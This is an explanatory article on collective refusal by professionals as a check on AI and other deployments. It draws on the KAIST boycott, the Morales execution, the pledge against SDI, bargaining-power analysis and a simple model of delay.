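# Collective refusal by professionals as a check on AI deployment

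## What collective refusal is and what a licence adds

In April 2018, 56 researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics declared a boycott of the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), a South Korean university that had just opened a military AI centre with the arms company Hanwha Systems. They refused to collaborate with any part of KAIST until its president gave assurances that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". The president gave these assurances within days, and the researchers called off the boycott, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (2018).

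Collective refusal is an agreed decision by members of an occupation not to do a particular piece of work because of what it would be used for or what it would do. Researchers and engineers have refused, or threatened to refuse, to build an AI system. Doctors have done the same over handing data to one, and nurses over working with one. The KAIST boycott is a borderline case because the signatories worked at other universities and had no weapons work of their own to refuse. They withheld joint research and academic visits because of what a centre elsewhere on the KAIST campus might produce.

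### How it differs from other kinds of protest

In a strike over pay, workers withhold all their work until the employer offers better terms. People who refuse a particular project usually carry on with the rest of the job, and a pay rise would not settle the dispute. Campaigns often mix the two. For *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025), Sum, Konvicka and colleagues interviewed 44 people who organise technology workers in the United States and found that they acted both to improve their own conditions and to protest against practices they thought unethical. At the London office of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, staff are due to vote on a union that would bargain for 1,200 employees. Its organisers want the agreement to include a right to refuse certain projects on ethical grounds, above all technology that lets armed forces automate killing, as Steinhorn reported in *DeepMind Employees Have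 Leverage* (2026). Such a clause would allow staff to refuse these projects, which today could be a breach of contract.

Conscientious objection needs only one person. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned from DeepMind in October 2026 over its military contracts (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Such departures may be fairly common in the field. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) cites a small British survey in which 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. Belfield uses the economist Albert Hirschman's terms "exit", for leaving an objectionable situation, and "voice", for trying to change it from inside. An employer can replace one person who leaves, but an agreement among colleagues makes that harder because it takes some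 of the most likely replacements out of the market at the same time.

Refusal differs from whistleblowing in that a refuser stops doing the work and may disclose nothing, while a whistleblower discloses information to a regulator or the press and may keep working. It also differs from a consumer boycott, in which customers withhold their money. The signatories in the KAIST case withheld their labour rather than their money, although newspapers called it a "boycott".

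Companies also turn customers away, but management makes that decision, whether or not staff were involved. Refusal by staff can lead to refusal by the company. In June 2018, Google announced that it would not renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon AI project, two months after some 3,000 employees had signed a letter against it.

### What a licence is

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics distinguishes between certifications and licences. A certification comes from a private body and attests that someone has the skill to do a job. A licence comes from a government agency and "conveys a legal authority to work in an occupation", according to the Bureau's *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*. A person therefore needs a licence to practise medicine but can work as a programmer without a certification.

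Licensing law allows only licence holders to do certain work, known as reserved acts, such as prescribing a drug or sealing an engineering drawing. A register lists the people who may perform these acts, so that an employer, a patient or a court can check. Licence holders must also follow a code of conduct, which imposes duties that their employer did not set and cannot waive. A board or regulator can discipline them for misconduct, in the worst case by striking them off the register, which ends their permission to perform reserved acts.

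Each of these parts affects refusal. If the refused work is a reserved act, the employer can replace the refuser only with another licence holder, who is bound by the same code. The code also gives refusers a shared ground for refusing that existed before the dispute. *Licensure Exemptions* (2023), a position statement of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), argues for licensing on the basis that someone in the chain of decision should have "a duty to safety that overrides all other considerations". Discipline can either encourage refusal or deter it. An unlicensed engineer who refuses an assignment risks losing a job, but a licensed professional can lose the right to practise for any employer, either by complying when the code forbids it or by refusing in a way that endangers a patient or client.

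### Who holds one

Doctors, nurses and lawyers need a licence to practise. Professional engineers need one in some roles. Most people who write software or train AI models have none. The Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for 2025 show how wide the gap is:

| US occupation group, 2025 | People employed | Share holding a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare practitioners and technical staff | 10.4 million | 71.3% |
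| Legal occupations | 1.9 million | 59.8% |
| Architecture and engineering | 3.7 million | 19.1% |
| Computer and mathematical occupations | 6.7 million | 6.4% |
| All workers | 163.5 million | 21.6% |

The groups are broad. Legal occupations, for instance, include paralegals as well as lawyers, which is why the share is not close to 100%. The figures also count any licence a worker holds, even if their current job doesn't require it, so 6.4% probably overstates the share of computing jobs that require one.

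The low figure for engineers has a legal cause. American states license engineers, but California, for example, exempts most of industry. Its general rule requires a licence for anyone who practises civil, electrical or mechanical engineering, according to Justia's *2009 California Business and Professions Code* (2009). A later section exempts engineering work by manufacturers, mining companies, utilities, research-and-development firms and other industrial corporations when the work relates to the company's own products, systems or services. The exemption covers employees, and counts consultants, temporary staff and contractors as employees, but it does not apply to civil engineering. The text was still in force in December 2025, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 6747*. California is also home to several frontier labs, the few companies that make the most capable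 general-purpose AI models. Their engineers are outside the licensing system because the general rule does not name software, and the exemption would release in-house staff even if it did.

Each state writes its own "industrial exemption", though people often speak of it as one national rule. Florida's list, as Bracken sets it out for the state's engineers, includes in-house engineers at firms that do not serve the public directly, along with engineers at public utilities, at defence, space and aerospace companies, and in state or federal government. That would cover a good deal of military AI. The NSPE counts 53 US states and territories with some kind of exemption, and wants legislatures to phase them out because exempt engineers do not carry the same legal and ethical duties as licensed ones. The mechanical engineers' society, ASME (2014), defended the exemption, arguing that wider licensing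 would burden engineers and companies with no added benefit to public safety. It also complained that states make it hard to carry a licence across their borders, and said it would reconsider if most licensing boards adopted a simpler system.

Software engineers in the United States once had their own licensing exam, first offered in 2013 by the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which sets the country's engineering exams. *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (NSPE, 2018) reports that the exam was developed by the National Society of Professional Engineers, two professional bodies in electrical engineering and computing, and the Texas licensing board. It drew only 81 candidates in five sittings, and 19 people registered for April 2018. According to NCEES, its rules call for a review of any exam that draws fewer than 50 first-time candidates over two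 consecutive sittings, and its board decided in February 2018 to discontinue the software exam after the April 2019 sitting.

American software engineers can still get a licence by taking the computer engineering exam, as IEEE-USA InSight noted when the software exam was being discontinued. The same article attributed the low numbers partly to a general engineering exam that candidates had to pass first, for which many programmers' training had not prepared them. That may well be so, but the exemptions seem to be the larger reason, since few people will study for a licence their employer does not require.

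### Building, supplying data and using

An AI system needs people's cooperation at three points, and they can refuse at any of them.

Professionals can refuse to build an AI system, whether that means doing research, writing code, training a model or adapting an existing model to a customer's purpose. The people who do this work are mostly the unlicensed professionals in the table above. In 2020, Belfield credited much of the AI community's success in past disputes to high demand for a small supply of skilled people, and noted that a larger supply would tend to weaken their position.

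They can refuse to supply the data. In UK and EU law, every set of personal data has a data controller, the body that decides why and how to use the data and answers for that use. A hospital is normally the controller of its patients' records, while a firm that only stores them on the hospital's instructions is not. When another body wants the data, the controller can set its terms in a data-sharing agreement, a document stating which records it will share, for what purpose, for how long and under what safeguards. The power to refuse therefore lies with the controller. Family doctors in England can withhold an agreement because their practices are the controllers of their patients' records, whereas a salaried hospital doctor can only object to a transfer.

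The law can take that choice away. The Dutch Healthcare Authority required mental health clinicians to submit data on about 800,000 patients to train an algorithm that would predict demand for care (IamExpat, *Dutch psychiatrists demand an end to sharing mental health data*). It could fine professionals who sent incomplete data or none (DutchNews.nl, *Watchdog disputes health regulator’s right to collect patient data*, 2022). Psychiatrists and psychologists who thought the demand broke their duty of confidentiality joined a coalition that went to court. In April 2025 a district court held that the authority had acted lawfully (PrivacyWeb, 2025), and three foundations then appealed under the name Vertrouwen in de GGZ (2025), "trust in mental health care". The licence gave clinicians a professional reason to refuse, but it also made them easy for a regulator to identify and fine.

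Professionals can refuse to use a system once it is in their workplace. A nurse can decline to act on an automated alert, and a doctor can decline to let software draft a patient's notes. Some groups write limits into a contract beforehand, as nurses at Allegheny General Hospital did (*Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars*, Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, 2026). Professionals can also withhold a sign-off, which is a licensed person's signature or approval that makes an output valid and makes that person answerable for it, such as a lawyer's signature on a court filing or an engineer's seal on a drawing.

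Licences are thus more common at the later points. The people who build AI seldom hold one, while those who keep sensitive records or use AI in hospitals and law firms often do. Whether a licence helps them depends on whether the work they withhold is a necessary act, one that a deployment cannot go ahead without because the law requires it or nobody else can do it.

### How to tell whether a refusal worked

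Campaigners tend to announce success when the other side makes a promise, and companies tend to say that they had planned the change anyway. Four questions help to get past both:

- Was the deployment stopped, altered or delayed?
- Was it displaced, meaning that another person, firm or country did the refused work instead?
- How long did the effect last?
- What else was pushing the same way?

The first result of a dispute over an AI system may not last. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) traced 43 public disputes, some of them started by employees or professional bodies, and found that success was often partial or reversible. Some institutions compensated the people who had complained but kept the system, and others abandoned a system only for a similar one to appear later. Quick victories tended to come where the harm was immediate and the institution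 had an easy alternative, as when the British government dropped its algorithm for grading school-leavers in 2020. Three campaigns against harms that had not yet happened, and that affected the other side's core interests, achieved much less. Three cases are few, and the sample omits disputes that never reached the news, but the pattern matters for professionals because, according to the study, they often object before anyone has been hurt.

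The KAIST boycott looks less clear-cut under these questions than it did in the headlines. What it stopped depends on what KAIST had been planning. Fortune (2018) cited local news reports that the project would produce software for missiles, unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters by the end of 2018. KAIST denied any intention of building autonomous weapons. If the denial was true, the researchers won a public commitment but no change in the work. The centre stayed open either way, and the Taipei Times (2018) reported that it would now concentrate on command and control, navigation for large uncrewed undersea vehicles, aircraft training, and the tracking and recognition of objects. In South Korea, the episode could even be read as defiance. Park's (2018) Korea Times report, *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'*, appeared under a line saying that KAIST vowed to develop "AI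 weapons" despite the controversy.

The promise bound only KAIST, so Hanwha could still take any weapons work to its own laboratories or to another partner. The two also kept working together. In August 2020 Hanwha Systems and KAIST agreed to collaborate on AI research (*Hanwha Systems Signs MOU with KAIST for AI Research Collaboration*, The Asia Business Daily). In July 2023 another Hanwha company, Hanwha Aerospace, opened a centre at KAIST to develop self-driving technology for military unmanned vehicles (*Hanwha Aero Partners with KAIST to Develop Autonomous Driving Technology*, The Asia Business Daily). Two years later KAIST was among more than ten partners in a Hanwha Systems agreement on defence AI, which was to begin with a model of the battlefield for air defence (*Hanwha Systems Forms Academia-Industry Partnership for "Sovereign AI" Development*, The Asia Business Daily). The 2018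 promise was narrow, ruling out only weapons without meaningful human control, so none of these projects necessarily broke it.

The university also faced other pressure. At the time of the boycott, the non-profit Future of Life Institute (2018) recalled that thousands of researchers had signed its 2015 open letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons. A United Nations group was about to meet in Geneva on the same subject, and 22 countries already backed a ban. A university president with an international reputation to protect would have had reason to give the assurance that week even if far fewer people had signed the boycott.

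## Finding the act a deployment cannot do without

The centre at KAIST stayed open without the boycotters' visits and joint research. Anyone planning a refusal should therefore find out early whether the other side needs what the refusers would withhold. A simple procedure helps:

1. List the steps between the design of the system and its daily use. Include the dull ones, such as approving the budget, transferring data and keeping records.
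2. Name the person who performs each step, by job and employer.
3. Ask whether law or scarcity makes that person necessary. The law may be a statute, a licensing rule or a court order, and scarcity depends on how much time the other side has to find someone else.
4. Ask who could change the rule or supply a substitute, and how quickly.

If the law requires professionals to fill a role, or few others can fill it, their refusal should hold until someone changes the rule or finds a substitute. Otherwise the role is only customary, and the deployer can fill it some other way.

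Two American disputes from before modern AI had very different outcomes. In 2006, two anaesthesiologists withdrew from an execution in California, and the state called it off within a day. In the mid-1980s, thousands of scientists refused money from a missile-defence programme, but its budget kept growing.

### The execution of Michael Morales

California planned to execute Michael Morales, who had raped and murdered a 17-year-old girl, at 12:01 a.m. on 21 February 2006. The state executed prisoners by injecting a sedative, then a drug that paralyses the muscles, then one that stops the heart. Morales sued in federal court, and Judge Jeremy Fogel heard the case. Both sides agreed that the second and third drugs would cause a conscious person an unconstitutional level of pain. Records from at least six earlier executions suggested that the prisoners had kept breathing longer than the sedative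 should have allowed, as Fogel (2006) recounts in *Morales v. Tilton*.

On 14 February, Fogel offered the state two ways to keep the execution date. It could use sedatives alone, or it could have a qualified expert make sure that Morales was unconscious before he received the painful drugs. Otherwise Fogel would postpone the execution and hold a hearing. The state chose the expert and hired two anaesthesiologists. Fogel (2008) points out in *In the Eye of the Storm* that the state made this choice itself, although newspapers reported that he had ordered doctors to take part.

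The choice changed one step of the procedure, as described in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *Morales v. Hickman* (2006):

| Step | Who performed it before | Who had to perform it now |
|---|---|---|
| Placing the intravenous lines | A qualified or legally authorised person | No change |
| Injecting the drugs | Team members outside the sealed chamber | No change |
| Checking that the prisoner was unconscious | Nobody in the chamber | An anaesthesiologist in the chamber |
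| Pronouncing death | A physician | No change |

National, state and specialist medical societies condemned the order and reminded doctors that their ethics forbade them to take part, as O'Reilly (2006) reported in *Controversial California ruling focuses on physician role in execution*. But the Medical Board of California, which could have revoked a doctor's licence, did not intervene and said that state law did not preclude doctors from participating, according to California Healthline's *Anesthesiologist Decline to Supervise Execution After Criticism*.

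The two anaesthesiologists had agreed to attend on the understanding that they would only observe. Prison officials had apparently told them this, while the state's lawyers were telling the court that the doctors would keep Morales unconscious. On 19 February, the Ninth Circuit approved the execution and said it understood that, if Morales woke, the doctors would have authority to take "all medically appropriate steps", alone or with the injection team, to make him unconscious again. The doctors received the opinion on the evening of 20 February, three or four hours before the execution, and almost immediately said that they could not go ahead. A prison spokesman read out their statement, carried by WLRN (2006), which said that the opinion might require them to intervene personally and that this "would clearly be medically unethical".

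They had hoped for "a positive role" in verifying a humane procedure, according to their statement as quoted in the Death Penalty Information Center's *Twenty Years Since the Last Scheduled Execution in California*. At least one of them kept helping the state. A week later he advised officials at the governor's office to drop the two painful drugs, and in September he testified as the state's main medical expert. He seems to have objected to the task rather than to the death penalty.

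The state then turned to the option it had passed over, a sedative alone, and moved the execution to 7.30 that evening. Fogel had almost no evidence on how this would work, and allowed it only if someone licensed to give intravenous injections injected the drug directly, inside the chamber. This was a much less demanding qualification than an anaesthesiologist's. The prison's execution teams had included a registered nurse and other people licensed to place intravenous lines, so the state may already have known people who qualified. But the death warrant was valid only for that day, and late in the afternoon the state gave up. According to Human Rights Watch, the warden said the state could not comply with the judge's orders. Fogel records that the two sides disputed whether the state had failed to find a qualified person or had chosen not to.

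### What the refusal did in California, and what the lawsuits did

California has not executed anyone since January 2006. Litigation explains most of that pause better than the two doctors' refusal does.

Morales's lawsuit had also made the doctors' refusal possible, since without it no rule would have required an anaesthesiologist. But the lawsuit had not stopped the execution. Fogel had given conditional permission, the Ninth Circuit had upheld it, and the Supreme Court had declined to step in. When the doctors withdrew, the state could not meet the condition it had chosen. It then could not or would not meet the replacement condition, so the execution was automatically postponed.

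After the September hearing, Fogel found that the prison screened and trained its execution team badly, mixed the sedative wrongly and kept unreliable records. These problems had little to do with the doctors. In December 2006 he called the state's practice "broken" but said "it can be fixed". He also agreed with the state that the Constitution does not necessarily require a medical professional at an execution, and said he had meant the anaesthesiologist option to apply only once. So less than ten months after the doctors refused the role, it was no longer necessary.

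Other obstacles then blocked executions. A state appeal court struck down the revised procedure because officials had adopted it without public notice and comment (Prison Legal News, *California's Lethal Injection Protocol Invalidated for Failure to Comply with APA*). In 2016, voters exempted execution procedures from that requirement (State of California, *Notice of Filing of Regulations*, 2018). Governor Gavin Newsom halted executions in 2019, and in November 2026 he announced that he was commuting every death sentence in the state to life without parole (Faheid and Sayers, *Newsom commutes sentences of all California death row prisoners*, 2026). The state had 548 such sentences, according to Greenwood (*Where California's next governor stands on death penalty*, 2026).

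The refusal stopped Morales's execution on the day it was scheduled and forced a hearing that the state had been trying to avoid. That is a large effect for two people to have, but it does not explain why California went the next twenty years without an execution.

### How other states shielded or replaced doctors

Missouri came closest to testing the effect of scarcity alone. In June 2006, a federal judge ruled that a board-certified anaesthesiologist must make sure that prisoners were sufficiently sedated during executions. The president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists wrote to its 40,000 members urging them to "steer clear". The Los Angeles Times reported in *Missouri Says It Can't Find Execution Doctor* that the state wrote to 298 anaesthesiologists in Missouri and southern Illinois, and none agreed to take part. State lawyers told the judge that enforcing his requirement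 might end the death penalty in Missouri.

They got rid of the requirement instead. A federal appeals court reversed the ruling in June 2007 in *Taylor v. Crawford*. Hansen (2007) wrote in the court's opinion that he knew of no decision under which "the Constitution requires a physician to become the executioner", as quoted in The New York Sun's *Court Paves Way for Missouri Executions*. Missouri's legislature also passed a law that hid the identity of execution staff, let them sue anyone who named them and barred licensing boards from disciplining them. By 2014, an unnamed board-certified anaesthesiologist was on the execution team, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doctors assist in executions despite ethics rules* (2014). When campaigners complained to the anaesthesiologists' certifying board, it said it could not act without a name. Missouri executed eight people between November 2013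 and July 2014, as Bye (2014) noted in a dissent in *Zink v. Lombardi*. They included Michael Taylor, whose lawsuit had led to the anaesthesiologist requirement.

In North Carolina, the licensing board applied the pressure. State law required a physician to be present at every execution. In January 2007, the North Carolina Medical Board announced that it would allow doctors to be present but might discipline any who assisted. The state then adopted a procedure that required a doctor to monitor the prisoner, but could not find one willing to risk their licence. A court cancelled Allen Holman's execution, scheduled for that March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *North Carolina Department of Correction v. North Carolina Medical Board*.

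The prison authorities sued the board and won. In May 2009, the state's Supreme Court held that the law "envisions physician participation in executions in some professional capacity", so the board could not punish doctors for taking part. American Medical News (2009) reported that the decision overturned the country's only medical board policy making participation punishable. The dissent argued that any change to the board's authority should be left to the legislature, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *North Carolina Supreme Court Overrules State Medical Board's Ban on Doctor Participation* (2025).

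The legislature later went further than the court. In 2013 it barred any board from disciplining a health professional for assisting, and in 2015 it allowed a nurse, physician assistant, paramedic or emergency medical technician to monitor the injection in a doctor's place, according to the North Carolina General Assembly's *NC General Statutes*. A doctor now only has to be on the premises and pronounce death afterwards. The state had still not resumed executions by 2021, for reasons the Clearinghouse describes as unrelated, so the long pause, as in California, is poor evidence that a refusal is still preventing them.

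Other state medical boards seldom tried what North Carolina's did. *The Role of State Medical Boards in Regulating Physician Participation in Executions* (Alper, 2009) reports that the vast majority took no public position and few seriously investigated complaints. California law now protects both doctors who take part in executions and those who refuse. Licensing bodies may not discipline doctors for authorised execution work, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Penal Code*, and nobody may compel them to attend an execution or punish them for declining, according to another section on FindLaw. The protection for refusing matters to anyone whose work the law makes necessary, because the law may also compel them to do it, as the Dutch clinicians found when their regulator demanded patient data.

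After a botched lethal injection in Tennessee in May 2026, dozens of the state's medical professionals told the governor that their colleagues should not help with any execution, whatever the method, as Sweeney (2026) reported in *After failed execution, health workers say Tennessee's method flouts medical ethics*.

### The pledge against the Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983, President Ronald Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear missiles obsolete. The research programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), aimed to find and destroy Soviet missiles in flight, partly with weapons in space. Critics called it "Star Wars".

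In 1985, physicists at Cornell University and the University of Illinois began circulating a pledge neither to seek nor to accept SDI money. By May 1986 about 6,500 academic scientists and engineers had signed, including some 3,700 professors and senior researchers. More than half of the faculty in the country's 20 leading physics departments had signed. The pledge argued that no defence could be reliable enough to protect the population, and that trying to build one would speed up the arms race. It also warned that well-known universities would give the programme legitimacy that could help it in Congress.

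David Parnas, a software engineer, made the best-known technical case against the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). He had long advised the US Navy on software and did not object to military work. In June 1985, he resigned from an SDI panel on computing for battle management, and he published his reasons that year as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*.

His argument starts from the fact that software is harder to test than most other engineered products. The behaviour of a bridge or an amplifier varies smoothly, so engineers can test it at some points and infer what happens in between. A program can work for one input and fail completely for the next, and a large one has too many states to test them all. Programmers therefore make large systems dependable by putting them into use and correcting the errors that turn up.

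SDI software could not go through that process. Nobody could stage a realistic nuclear attack to test it. Its designers would not know exactly what the missiles and decoys would look like, and some of its own sensors and computers would fail during the battle. The battle would end too quickly for anyone to repair a fault. Parnas did not think that mathematical proofs of correctness, new programming languages or the AI of the time would solve these problems. He concluded that the United States could never trust the shield enough to give up its missiles, while the Soviet Union would have to plan as though it might work.

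The rest of the panel disagreed, concluding in its report at the end of 1985 that the software was feasible if designers divided the defence into loosely coordinated parts that they could test separately. Parnas answered that the parts would still need one another's data and that each would be a very large program. Neither view was tested in practice, because the United States did not build the full system.

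Neither the pledge nor the resignation stopped the funding. Congress gave SDI about $1.4 billion for fiscal year 1985, about $2.8 billion for 1986 and more than $3 billion a year for the rest of the decade. Programme officials said they had more proposals from universities than they could fund.

The procedure at the start of this section would have predicted this outcome. Universities did a small part of the research, while weapons laboratories and defence contractors received most of the budget. No law required professors to approve the research, and scientists who had not signed could take the grants that signatories turned down. The panel that Parnas left was advisory and finished its report without him. Only Congress could approve the funding, and none of the signatories were members.

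They did hope to influence Congress, and the claim that they succeeded is harder to dismiss. Congress regularly gave SDI less than the administration requested. For 1986, it approved about $2.8 billion of the $3.7 billion requested. A protest by thousands of physicists probably helped the sceptics. But Congress had already trimmed the 1985 request the year before the pledge began, and its members had other reasons for the cuts, including the federal deficit and a treaty with the Soviet Union that limited missile defences. The pledge may have deepened the cuts a little, but its effect would be hard to measure now.

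The end of the Cold War is a more natural explanation for the end of SDI, but it does not fully match the budget either. Funding fell to about $2.9 billion for 1991, then rose to about $4 billion for 1992, after the administration had shifted to defence against smaller attacks. In 1993 the Clinton administration renamed the organisation and gave priority to defence against shorter-range missiles, so missile-defence research continued after both the pledge and the collapse of the Soviet Union.

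### Why two doctors achieved more than 6,500 scientists

The anaesthesiologists withheld participation that a court had made a condition of a single event on a fixed date. They were close to impossible to replace on the night of 20 February 2006, because the state had only hours to look and their societies had already made replacements hard to find. The scientists withheld their share of a research effort spread over many institutions and years. They were fairly easy to replace throughout the 1980s, because no particular person had to act by any set date. The number of people who must refuse therefore depends on where in the process they work.

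The doctors' position was also strong for only about a day, and it would have weakened once the state had a week to find a nurse or prepare a different method. A group that controls a necessary act should expect the other side to start looking for a way around it immediately, and should decide in advance what it wants to win before the other side finds one.

### Mistaking custom for necessity and overlooking substitutes

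A role can seem to require a particular profession because members of that profession have always filled it. Missouri relied on one surgeon, Alan Doerhoff, for more than 50 executions, and a physician there prepared the drugs and placed the intravenous lines. But when no anaesthesiologist would come forward in 2006, the state told the court that an emergency medical technician might fill some of the medical roles. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2014 that Texas, which executed more people than any other state, required only someone "medically trained", such as a phlebotomist or a military corpsman.

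To tell whether a deployment can do without certain professionals, one has to find the document that requires their involvement and check who else it would accept. If a hospital has nurses review every alert from a prediction tool, the requirement may come from a statute, the supplier's instructions or only the hospital's policy. If it comes only from hospital policy, management can change it the day the nurses refuse.

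Substitutes are easy to miss because people tend to look only for another member of the same profession. California could have replaced the anaesthesiologist with a different method, because using only a sedative would have removed the reason to monitor Morales's consciousness. Missouri was using a single sedative, pentobarbital, by 2014. Secrecy can also produce a substitute. None of the 298 anaesthesiologists Missouri wrote to accepted, but the state later had one on its execution team under a law that hid the doctor's name. Counting the people who refuse to do the work openly may therefore overstate how hard it is to find someone who will do it.

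A new rule is usually the slowest substitute to arrive, and it may also last the longest. North Carolina's legislature let other staff stand in for a doctor eight years after the medical board's announcement. Legislators who want AI to do work that now needs a professional's sign-off can change the rule before anyone refuses to sign.

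## Estimating leverage and holding a group together

Few groups could stop a deployment within a day, the way the two anaesthesiologists stopped an execution. Most people who consider refusing could eventually be replaced, so they need to estimate how much their absence would hurt the other side and how long they could keep refusing.

Leverage is the harm that refusers can do to the other side compared with the harm they suffer themselves. Labour economists use "bargaining power" in much the same sense. According to Dau-Schmidt and Ellis in *The Relative Bargaining Power of Employers and Unions*, a union has more bargaining power when the employer loses a lot of sales in a strike and the members lose little pay and few jobs.

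In 2020, Belfield applied this idea to people who work in AI. He built on Hirschman's distinction between exit and voice. The two support each other in practice, because managers have more reason to listen to people who could easily leave. In a 2019 interview that Belfield quotes, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, advised researchers to "vote with their feet" and said there were not enough of them to go around.

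### Five factors in bargaining power

Belfield took five factors from Dau-Schmidt and Ellis and asked how each applied to AI staff:

| Factor | What helps the refusers | Belfield's view of AI staff in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | The employer cannot stockpile it before a dispute | Favourable: online services need constant maintenance, and companies that sell to the public fear bad publicity |
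| Technology of production | The work needs many people or rare skills, so a skeleton crew cannot cover it | Favourable: skilled staff were hard to replace |
| Economic conditions | Demand for the product is high and replacements are scarce | Favourable, though universities were training more people |
| Structure of bargaining | The workers' organisation can hold out longer than the employer | Unfavourable: few staff had a union, and many had signed non-disclosure agreements |
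| Commitment | Few people give in and go back to work | Fairly high, but uncertain among newcomers |

His expectation that the structure of bargaining would go on favouring employers has held up best. Union membership in the American technology industry is still just under 6%, according to Emily Mazo, a Columbia University researcher interviewed in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push* (Bansal, 2026).

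Ordinary programmers have lost bargaining power, as Belfield thought they might, but mainly because employers cut jobs rather than because more people trained as programmers. Bansal reports that companies laid off close to 400,000 technology workers between the start of 2025 and June 2026. These layoffs cover every kind of technology job, so they are weak evidence about the few researchers who can train a frontier model, and who may be as hard to replace as ever. Belfield also expected companies to keep relying on highly skilled labour, which looks less certain now that AI can do part of the work.

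Companies have also adapted in a way the five factors do not cover. Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide*, reports that some contracts now bar the company from cancelling because of pressure from its workers. Bargaining power concerns what the parties lose if they fail to agree, but such a clause increases what the company loses by agreeing, so managers may hold out through a dispute they would once have settled.

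### When experts persuade

Refusers can also win by persuading people. Belfield describes the AI community as an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share knowledge, beliefs and aims, and whom policymakers accept as an authority. He took five conditions for such a network's influence from Cross (2012), in *Rethinking epistemic communities twenty years later*:

- The issue is uncertain and prominent.
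- The experts can reach decision-makers and understand them.
- The field has respected data, and the experts' aims fit the norms of existing institutions.
- They act early, or while officials still treat the matter as technical.
- They are credible, and more united than the people arguing against them.

Belfield thought that AI researchers met most of these conditions in 2020. He expected them to keep their access to decision-makers, but also expected the issue to become less new and more political, and the terms of debate to harden. He warned that people who wanted technology companies to work with the armed forces might become the more united side. That seems to have happened, at least for a time. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, describes large AI companies as doing more military work with less resistance from staff, although most of the evidence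 comes from outside academic journals. Reis also argues that governments have reason to rely on powerful AI companies and therefore to avoid constraining them, which would make officials harder to persuade.

Cross argues that uncertainty is a weaker cause of experts' influence than scholars have assumed, so the loss of novelty may matter less than Belfield feared. Unity matters for both persuasion and pressure, and it is the condition a group can influence most.

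### A simple model of delay

The following model is only an illustration, but it shows which numbers a group should try to find out. A project has N people and needs a share m of them to keep going. A share r refuses, and the employer finds h replacements a month. If the share still working, 1 − r, is at least m, the project carries on. If it is below m, the project stops until the employer has filled the gap:

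delay in months = N × (m − (1 − r)) / h

| Case | N | m | r | h | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few people refuse | 100 | 0.8 | 0.12 | 10 | None |
| Half refuse | 100 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 10 | 3 months |
| Two of five specialists refuse | 5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 4 months |
| Every licence holder refuses a reserved act | 100 | 0.8 | 1 | Near 0 | Until the rule changes |

In the first case, 88 people remain and the project needs only 80. In the second, 50 remain, so the employer must hire 30 people at a rate of 10 a month. The first 20 refusals cause no delay, and each one after that adds about three days.

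In the third case, a small team inside a larger project needs four of its five members but has only three left, and finding one replacement takes four months. Two specialists can therefore cause a longer delay than 50 people whose skills are easier to find. A group should work out N for the smallest team the project cannot do without, rather than for the whole company.

When every licence holder refuses to perform an act reserved for them, an employer with 80 posts to fill has almost nobody it can lawfully hire. At one recruit a year, filling the posts would take 80 years. In practice, the delay lasts until somebody changes the rule. Missouri took about a year to remove its requirement for an anaesthesiologist.

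The model leaves out a lot. Real projects usually slow down before they stop, and new recruits take time to become useful, so a small refusal may do more than the model predicts. But managers can move staff from other projects, drop a feature or persuade some refusers to return.

Leverage also depends on how much the refusers lose, not only on the delay they cause. Suppose that half the staff refuse, as in the second case, and that each month of delay costs the company $2 million. Each of the 50 refusers loses a job that paid $15,000 a month and needs six months to find another. The company loses $6 million, and the refusers together lose $4.5 million. Now suppose that layoffs elsewhere have put many programmers out of work, so the company can hire 20 people a month and the refusers need a year to find new jobs. The company's loss falls to $3 million, and the refusers' loss rises to $9 million.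 A weak job market reduces leverage both by making replacements easier to find and by making refusal more expensive.

### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

People asked to join a refusal often answer that it would make no difference. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this argument in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees it would be better if nobody did the research, but says someone else will do it anyway. If that is true, a scientist who refuses gives up the job without preventing any harm.

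One reply is that people should keep their own hands clean whatever others do. Glover was not persuaded, because this seems to put a person's own virtue ahead of what happens to the victims. Other replies question whether the outcome would really be the same:

- **Delay.** A replacement takes time to find, and a later deployment may do less harm, or meet a new law or a new government.
- **Cost.** The employer may have to pay more to attract someone, which leaves less money for the rest of the project.
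- **Lower quality.** The employer presumably hired its first choice, so the substitute is likely to be less good at the job.
- **Signalling.** A refusal tells colleagues, customers and the public that someone who understands the work thinks it is wrong.

The reply about quality can count against refusing, because if the most careful people leave a dangerous project, less careful people will run it. The philosopher Bernard Williams raised a similar difficulty in 1973 with the case of George, a chemist who is offered a job in weapons research and knows the next candidate would pursue it with more zeal. Someone who could make a harmful system safer from inside has a stronger reason to stay than someone who could only speed up its development.

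Glover also considered the related excuse that one person's share of the harm is too small to count. He imagined 100 bandits who each steal a bowl of 100 beans from a different villager. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every villager's bowl. No bandit makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but all the villagers still go hungry. An engineer who writes a small part of a large system is in a similar position to the bandits in the second week.

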